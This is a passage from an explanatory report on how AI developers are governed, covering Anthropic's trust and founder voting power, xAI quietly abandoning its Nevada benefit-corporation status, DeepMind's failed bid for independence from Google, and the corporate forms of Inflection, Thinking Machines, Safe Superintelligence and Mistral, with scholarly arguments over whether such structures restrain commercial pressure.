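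The Trust should formally last longer because Class T has no end date, but the founders may outlast many trustees. After three years, Shah is the only one of the five original trustees still serving, while all seven founders became members of the company that holds Class F. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them leave.

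Anthropic could have kept investors from gaining control without strengthening the founders, for example by attaching the 50.1% to the Trust's Class T share. That would have made four or five part-time trustees extremely powerful, and the founders had good reason to worry about how well such a small group would use that power. But because this alternative existed, the need to protect the mission from the market does not by itself justify giving the majority to management. Justifying that also requires believing that the founders will protect the mission better than the trustees would.

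Investors now have very little voting power to push Anthropic away from its mission. The founders have more, especially if employees support them. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on how much the founders would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to look like a normal company to investors.

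### Who could stop a dangerous model

According to Stokel-Walker, the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board.

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, although Bilanz described the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can advise the company and replace the directors they elect.

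If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model and the three directors chosen by the general vote supported them, the Trust's directors could still stop the release by four votes to three. The Trust would need to have filled all four of its seats, and all four directors would have to vote against the release. If one of them sided with the executives, the board would approve it by four votes to three. The trustees could replace that director, but perhaps not before the release. The founders' 50.1% would not count in the board's decision, since stockholders do not vote on releasing models.

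This example also assumes that the decision reaches the board. Trustees receive reports before a release, which should give them a chance to raise concerns, but the release does not require their approval. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee with written authority to halt a model. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the executives or directors, or find new directors who agreed with them.

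## xAI's benefit status and how it ended

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, had neither a charity nor a trust to protect its stated purpose. It relied on its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, and gave that up within 14 months. The change went largely unnoticed for more than a year. Musk later merged xAI with the social network X and then with SpaceX, his rocket company.

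### The filings of March 2023

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp., a for-profit company, filed articles of incorporation on March 9, 2023. The page classifies the company as an ordinary domestic corporation. A Nevada benefit corporation is formed under the same general law and differs mainly in that its articles must state that it is one.

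xAI's stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. This is the statute's own definition of a general public benefit, so xAI was promising only what every Nevada benefit corporation has to promise. It could have added a specific benefit, such as developing AI safely, and declared that this came first. The quoted purpose mentions neither AI nor safety.

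The Decoder also reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance each year, but the law lets a company assess itself.

Musk was xAI's only director, and Jared Birchall, his wealth manager, was its secretary. Fan and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that this set xAI apart from Anthropic, where a trust chooses some of the directors. They write that Musk started xAI because he put AI safety first and thought large technology companies did not. However, they quote a description on xAI's website that gives its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe".

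### How the status ended

Nevada's records show that xAI no longer had benefit status by May 9, 2024. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), a company ends this status by deleting from its articles the statement that it is a benefit corporation. To do so, xAI therefore needed a proposal from its board, which meant Musk, and a two-thirds vote of every class and series of stock.

It is not publicly known who held xAI's shares or how they voted. xAI was a private company, and Fan and Nguyen found very little about how it was funded before May 2024. Musk presumably held a large block, but unless he owned two-thirds of every class, he needed other shareholders to agree to end the benefit status. If early investors had a separate series of preferred stock, holders of just over a third of that series could have blocked the change.

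Nevada law gives shareholders a right to a buyout if they object to their company becoming a benefit corporation, but not if they object to it giving up that status. The law also does not require the company to tell the public that it has given up the status.

### Fifteen months unnoticed

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the news channel CNBC made the change widely known in August 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarized CNBC's report, using the Delaware term for Nevada's version of the form.

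Until then, outsiders continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation. In May 2025, a year after that status ended, Fortune (2025) named xAI and Anthropic as AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, called xAI a benefit corporation in an article published that spring and made it one of their three case studies of unusual governance. Musk's own lawyer still called it a benefit corporation that May.

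The lawyer may not have known. If so, even people who worked closely with Musk had not heard the news. The professors' mistake is understandable because, to avoid it, they would have had to check the state's records again after first confirming the status. Neither mistake shows that xAI meant to mislead anyone, but xAI benefited from the confusion.

### The possible reasons

xAI has given no public reason for dropping the status. Musk came closest to the subject in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the lawyers asked him about charities rather than benefit corporations. Asked why xAI was not a charity, he said that "for profit companies can be socially beneficial", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue artificial general intelligence, he replied,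 "I did. I created OpenAI," and then, "Why would I create another one?" (Piedmont Exedra).

These answers explain why xAI had investors, but a benefit corporation can have them too. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk avoided saying more about xAI because SpaceX was about to go public and securities rules limited what he could say. That would not explain his silence in 2024 or 2025.

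**Raising money** is the explanation with the best circumstantial support. On May 26, 2024, 17 days after the date state records give for the end of its benefit status, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Fidelity. The round valued the company at $24 billion, including the new money. Making the change before the new investors held their shares was also easier, because they would otherwise have voted on it as a separate series and could have blocked it.

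But no investor or document has publicly connected the two events. Anthropic was raising billions of dollars as a Delaware benefit corporation around the same time, so investors evidently could accept the form. They might have been less happy with Nevada's version, which requires a public report and lets more people sue.

**Avoiding obligations** is plausible for a similar reason. A Nevada benefit corporation's annual report is normally due within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year. If xAI used the calendar year, its first report would have been due by April 29, 2024, ten days before the date in the state's records. It is unclear whether xAI ever published one, but once it gave up benefit status, it no longer had to publish further reports.

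xAI has since fought another disclosure rule. It sued to block a California law that requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train their models, and appealed after a district court declined to suspend the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, filed a brief on California's side, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The case suggests that xAI dislikes compulsory disclosure, but it is weak evidence of what Musk was thinking in 2024. A company may object to revealing its training data without minding a general report on its social impact.

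**Simplifying later mergers** is the explanation with the least evidence. A Nevada benefit corporation needs two-thirds of each class of stock to approve a merger or conversion that would end its status, or a sale of nearly all its property outside the normal course of business. Without the status, xAI did not have to meet this requirement in either of its later mergers. But the first came more than ten months after the change and the second 21 months after, and no public evidence shows that Musk was planning them in May 2024.

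### From X to SpaceX

xAI acquired X in March 2025 in exchange for stock. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Fan and Nguyen noted that Musk was on both sides, and that it was unclear whether the terms were as fair as those two independent companies would have negotiated. They thought shareholders might sue over it. The benefit status would not have prevented this problem, which ordinary corporate law already covers.

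SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, again in exchange for stock. The Next Web (2026) reported that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received roughly a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, described both acquisitions as deals between companies "under common control".

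SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and has two classes of common stock. The figures for Musk's holdings come from investingLive (2026), which took them from the May version of the prospectus.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per share | One | Ten |
| Election of directors | Votes with Class B on the remaining directors | Elects a majority alone, and votes with Class A on the rest |
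| Musk's share of the class before the listing | 12.3% | 93.6% |

Together these holdings gave Musk 85.1% of the votes. On these figures, SpaceX would have to issue more than six times as many new Class A shares as it already had to bring him below half. Even then, he could choose most of the directors as long as he held most of the Class B votes, because new Class A shares do not dilute the separate Class B vote.

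Public shareholders also have few ways to challenge how Musk uses this control. According to New Space Economy (2026), the prospectus states that only Musk can dismiss himself, and it requires shareholders to take disputes to arbitration instead of bringing class actions or asking for a jury trial. A shareholder needs $1 million of stock or a 3% stake to submit a proposal.

SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds connected to trade unions and owned no SpaceX stock, objected that these rules made it harder to hold SpaceX's management accountable. It also wrote to US securities regulators about gaps in SpaceX's disclosures about xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the June 3 version of the prospectus did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left in February and March. The co-founders were the people most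 likely to have held enough shares to question Musk's decisions in 2024, and most were gone by the time the public could buy SpaceX stock.

### What the directors owe now

SpaceX now owns the AI business through X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. Before the February 2026 merger, the parent was a corporation, X.AI Holdings Corp. Nevada's benefit corporation law does not cover limited liability companies, so a benefit corporation could not have become one and kept its status.

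The LLC's operating agreement largely sets its managers' duties, but SpaceX's board matters more in practice because SpaceX controls the LLC. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes it as a Texas corporation. SpaceX's directors have the same duties as directors of an ordinary corporation, so they need not balance the company's financial interests against a public benefit.

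They also have to consider a much broader business than xAI was in 2023. The AI segment of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, includes the Grok models, X and the computing behind them. Anthropic, one of its main competitors, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX as a whole, including X and xAI, lost $4.9 billion in 2025.

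### Publicity or a weak constraint

Critics can reasonably see the benefit status as publicity. The Decoder's article presented xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic, although no outside body chose xAI's directors. xAI then dropped the status without an announcement while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and it was still getting credit for the status a year later.

Musk has a partial answer to the charge of hypocrisy. He testified that he did not oppose for-profit AI companies, only turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". xAI began as a for-profit and held no charitable assets, so dropping its benefit status could not support a charitable trust claim. But he conceded that being a for-profit "creates some safety risk" at an AI company, including xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

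There is also little sign that xAI worked hard to publicize the status. If it had wanted good publicity, it could have named a benefit that sounded more impressive than the statute's standard wording. Musk's lawyers may have chosen the form at the start and later found it inconvenient.

xAI's defenders could add that losing its benefit status hardly mattered, because Musk controlled the company anyway. Nevada law mostly supports this point, given who it allows to sue over a benefit corporation's purpose.

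| Who can sue in Nevada | Who that was at xAI in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| The company itself | Musk, as sole director, would have decided |
| Any director | Musk |
| A shareholder with 2% of a class or series | Possibly co-founders, employees or early investors |
| Holders of 5% of a parent company | Nobody, unless another company owned at least half of xAI |
| Anyone else named in the articles or bylaws | Not publicly known |

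A co-founder with enough stock could have sued, but would probably have lost. The law required Musk only to consider the public's interests, and xAI could not have owed damages for failing to create a benefit. A lawsuit would also have meant challenging the person who controlled the company and could decide the co-founder's future there.

This is a good argument that the status did little to constrain Musk's decisions, but it only weakly justifies adopting the status, since a legal form that barely limits a company's controlling owner gives the public little reason to trust the company. It also doesn't explain why xAI removed the status. Investors may have asked for the change, or xAI may have found even the light obligations unwelcome.

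The annual report was probably the most useful thing the public lost. Musk would have been responsible for it as sole director, so it might have been flattering, but xAI would still have had to explain how it pursued a public benefit and what hindered this. Outsiders could have compared those claims with how xAI trained and released Grok.

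## The forms other developers chose

xAI went from a benefit corporation to an ordinary company. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to go the other way, from a subsidiary of Google to something closer to a charity, and Google refused. Several newer developers have chosen the benefit corporation, while others state a mission without any legal duty that outsiders can easily confirm.

| Developer | Form | Who controls it | Change |
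|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google subsidiary since 2014 | Alphabet, Google's parent | Sought a separate structure until 2021 |
| Inflection AI | Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Its board, with no known trust or charity above it | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 but kept the form |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC, founded in 2025 | Mira Murati, through extra votes on the board | None known |
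| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit company, founded in 2024 | Not disclosed | None known |
| Mistral AI | French simplified joint-stock company, founded in 2023 | Its shareholders, under its articles | None known |
| Discovery Loop | PBC, announced in 2026 | Not disclosed | New |

Meta is an ordinary listed corporation that Mark Zuckerberg controls through shares with extra votes. Google belongs to Alphabet, also an ordinary listed corporation, whose two founders have long held most of the votes. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists both simply as for-profit companies, along with the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which work under different company law.

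### DeepMind's terms of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes the terms, drawing on 25 mostly anonymous sources. DeepMind still had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by making games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating to get Google's money and computing power while keeping control.

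The result was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. The members' names were secret, but one source told Hodson that all three founders were among them. Another source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology.

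The contract covered only AGI, so it gave DeepMind's founders no special say over anything they built before AGI. Once the sale closed, Google owned all the shares of DeepMind, the other party to the contract. The agreement might have given the founders or the Ethics Board rights of their own, but without its text, outsiders can't tell whether anyone could have enforced it against Google.

### Seven years of asking for more

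When Google reorganized under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as the self-driving car unit Waymo later did. According to people familiar with the effort, Alphabet executives told him that AI was too strategic to separate and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff they planned to break away.

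DeepMind's founders proposed options to Google that included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to Singh's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, 2021). British nonprofits often use a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares for a parent company to own. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. OpenAI's founders had reached much the same conclusion in 2015, but they didn't need a parent company's approval to act on it.

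Google called off the talks in late April 2021. It reportedly told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money Google had put in. In public, Google has said only that DeepMind looked for the best structure to achieve its goals, and that this naturally changes over time.

The financial reason is believable. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million. Its later revenue also came from inside the group, and according to British filings, it used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to 2024. An independent DeepMind would have needed other backers, unless Google kept paying for research it no longer controlled. But the objection from 2015, that AI was too important to let go, probably mattered at least as much. Google could have afforded to fund a separate DeepMind, but it had little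 reason to help create a company that might later work with a competitor.

DeepMind's founders had some bargaining power. Hodson reported that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather pay for their work than see them join Facebook or Apple. The same kind of loyalty brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. But DeepMind's leaders made no public threat to leave together. One source said Alphabet had delayed the founders' final payouts from the sale by two years, which gave them a reason to stay.

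DeepMind's founders had a much stronger position in 2013, when Google needed their consent to buy the company, than after the sale, when they could get only what Google was willing to grant. Founders who want a purpose structure to survive a sale have to make it a condition of that sale. DeepMind's conditions dealt with a technology that did not yet exist.

### DeepMind after the talks

Singh reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. He gained far more influence over Google's products, but the unit was even harder to separate from the company.

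In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a Google senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers worried the old firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said London remained central and DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

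A 2026 agreement between Google and the US defense department suggests how far that autonomy extends. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes it as letting the department use Google's models for essentially whatever it wants, including autonomous weapons. The post adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen, and that Alex Turner resigned after failing to prevent the deal. An independent board might have refused, or might have changed its mind along with the rest of the industry, but DeepMind was a unit of Google and had no separate board to decide.

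Some of Google's most senior researchers chose a different form when they left that August. Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is an independent PBC. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* lists his co-founders as Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Google is an investor in the company and its cloud provider, two of the roles that gave Microsoft so much influence over OpenAI.

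### Inflection AI after its staff left

Suleyman also chose a PBC for Inflection AI, which he founded with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman after leaving DeepMind. *An Inflection point*, the company's statement introducing the chatbot Pi, said it had chosen the form because AI had reached a moment when a "responsible, safety-first approach matters more than ever".

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. Britain's competition regulator said the hires included almost the whole team, among them Suleyman and Simonyan, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring*. Microsoft also licensed Inflection's models and paid $650 million in all, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, which suggests the companies may have structured the deal this way to avoid the antitrust review that an acquisition can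 bring.

The arrangement also avoided the question of how benefit corporation status affects a sale. In Morrison Foerster's *Do public benefit corporations live up to the hype* (2024), the lawyer Susan Mac Cormac predicted that an AI company's benefit status would matter when someone tried to buy it. She said a PBC's board can, and often must, refuse a higher bid from a buyer who would not maintain the public benefit. "Must" seems too strong for Delaware, where the statute protects almost any informed and disinterested balancing decision. But even a strict duty to refuse such bids would have done little at Inflection, because nobody bought the company. Its directors owed a balancing duty when they agreed to the license, but its employees owed none and could resign.

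The British Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treated the hiring and the related agreements as a merger despite their legal form, then cleared them because they did not threaten competition in Britain. Benefit corporation law has no similar way to apply a company's purpose to another company when the people carrying it out move there.

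Inflection still exists and has kept its public benefit status. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that the company now sold mainly to businesses and considered the race to AGI a distraction. He described keeping Pi running as partly a way to carry out the company's public benefit. He said the legal form let Inflection make choices such as offering Pi for free, and gave people a way to ask why they should trust the company.

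White admitted that free users also taught Inflection how people use such systems at work, which an ordinary company could have counted as a good business reason. *Senior Android Engineer*, an undated job advertisement on Hirebase, gives Inflection's public benefit mission as using AI to improve "human well-being and productivity", which nearly any software company could claim to do. The legal duty still binds Inflection after the departures, but the company no longer competes at the frontier, and the people who adopted the duty now build models at an ordinary corporation.

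### Thinking Machines and its founder's votes

Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in November 2023, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company is a PBC that says it wants to make AI systems more accessible, understandable and customizable, according to eWeek. By July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*.

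While the company was negotiating that round, Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) described, citing The Information, a plan to give Murati as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one:

**Murati's votes = the other directors' votes + 1**

On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have four in total. Adding directors would not end her majority, because her votes would increase too. Wikipedia also reports that the founding shareholders' stock carries 100 times as many votes as other stock. If so, the founding shareholders could outvote everyone else with 1% of the shares, which would carry 100 votes for every 99 held by the others.

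Murati would win a vote of Thinking Machines' board on whether to release a model even if every other director disagreed. This is a stronger form of control than the Anthropic founders' majority of the stockholder vote, because Anthropic's board makes that decision and stockholders do not vote on it. The other directors of Thinking Machines also could not dismiss Murati the way four directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Altman.

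Murati would therefore decide how the company balances profit against its public benefit. Investors need 2% of the stock to sue over this, a stake worth $240 million at the 2025 valuation. Her votes protect the mission well against impatient investors as long as she remains committed to it, but the other board members could not stop her if she abandoned it.

### Safe Superintelligence and Mistral

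Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, shortly after he left OpenAI, and announced that safe superintelligence would be its only product. The company said its business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. It is a for-profit company with investors, and it does not appear to have described itself as a PBC. Delaware has no public list of benefit corporations, so its status is difficult to check.

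A company with no products faces no pressure from customers to release one, but its investors can still ask for a release. The company can also change its business model much more easily than its charter. Unless the charter says otherwise, whether the company keeps its founders' promise depends on who holds the votes.

Mistral AI, based in Paris, is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a form of French company whose shareholders can set most of the rules on control in its articles. Mistral says it wants to make advanced AI open and widely available. Since 2019, French law has let companies become a *société à mission*, which has social or environmental goals in its articles and an independent body that checks its progress. Mistral does not appear to have become one, so its mission is probably a statement of strategy rather than a legal duty.

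Microsoft also has a partnership with Mistral, but its position there is far weaker than at OpenAI. In May 2024, British regulators found that Microsoft would hold less than 1% of Mistral's shares and that the companies' other agreements would not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. Based on the evidence from 2024, Mistral has kept some independence from large technology companies without a purpose structure.

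### The case that form makes no difference

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, published a study for the AI Now Institute in November 2026 that compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies do. Lévesque classifies Google as a traditional for-profit corporation, OpenAI as a former nonprofit that is now a PBC, and Anthropic as a PBC with a trust. Lévesque argues that all three claim AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, but follow the market when it conflicts with that claim.

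Summarizing the study in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) wrote that these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that stock listings make the pressure worse. Training and running AI systems costs so much that companies must keep raising capital, and Lévesque doubts that a company in this position has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so would hurt it financially. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion even after its revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

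Much of the history fits this. OpenAI gave up its profit caps because investors wanted ordinary shares, and DeepMind's owner would not let it become anything like a nonprofit. Inflection's case fits less well, since its staff moved to a richer company without Inflection having to change its legal form.

However, the claim that all three resolve "any tensions" in favor of financial interest is too strong. Military work is a good test of it, because it offered each company money for uses that arguably conflicted with its stated aims. Google and OpenAI signed agreements with the Pentagon, and Anthropic refused. One could argue that the refusal was also commercial, because it appealed to Anthropic's staff and some of its customers. But if accepting and refusing a contract both count as following the market, no decision could count against the claim.

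The refusal shows that companies under the same pressure can behave differently, perhaps because of who runs them. There is no public sign that the trustees made the decision, so the refusal is not evidence that Anthropic's structure worked.

Much of what these companies did came before Anthropic's Trust could elect most of the board and before OpenAI adopted its current structure, so it is evidence about weaker or different arrangements. The sample is also only three companies, which differ in their founders, products and backers as well as their legal forms.

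### The case that control matters

Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, takes almost the opposite view of these structures' power. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (2026), he argues that "mission" directors control both companies. These directors may own little or no stock, do not answer to investors, and have missions that allow or even require them to sacrifice profit. Fried considers this arrangement dangerous for investors, especially at OpenAI, and doubts that it will help humanity.

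His main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When its founders sold it to Unilever in 2000, they secured independent directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove. These directors could protect the company's social mission at any cost to Unilever. Fried calls the experiment a spectacular failure.

Ben & Jerry's is an awkward example for Lévesque's argument because its independent directors did not always give in to financial pressure. However, the company could keep selling ice cream through a long dispute, while an AI company may lose its staff and computing power within days. DeepMind's founders also negotiated protections with a large buyer, but they got a contract about future technology instead of directors whom the buyer could not remove.

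Fried and Lévesque partly answer different questions, since Fried's evidence is about what mission directors have the power to do and Lévesque's is about what companies have done. Directors can have real power but rarely use it, because they agree with management or fear the consequences. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee delayed models is some evidence that directors do use their power.

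Other writers on these companies put more weight on who holds the votes than on benefit status. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from a venture capital firm, calls the PBC too new to have much of a record and recommends giving board votes to a trust or foundation with little or no stake in the profit. By this test, Anthropic's Trust is better designed than OpenAI's Foundation, whose main asset is its stock in the company it supervises. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* would require every AI company to become a benefit corporation with a stronger duty, ideally combined with a purpose trust.

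Critics respond that the form can do harm by reassuring people. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls its use by AI companies "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing", but still describes corporate governance as a tool that states and investors could strengthen. A law review article summarized by Longterm Wiki argues that commercial incentives steadily wear down ethical commitments, a process it calls "amoral drift", and that boards and fiduciary duties cannot stop this without new binding laws.

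Control can also come from outside the company's legal structure. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google steer AI startups through investment and cloud computing as well as ownership. This may explain some of the similar behavior that Lévesque observes, because companies with very different charters depend on a few of the same suppliers. A trust that elects a company's directors has no power over the prices those suppliers charge for computing.

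Lévesque does see some use in the stock listings, which allow shareholder activism and bring stricter duties under securities law. Activists will have trouble winning votes at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority, or electing directors at OpenAI, where the nonprofit chooses the board. Disclosure rules may be more useful, because a listed company that misleads investors about its mission or safeguards can be sued however its votes are divided.
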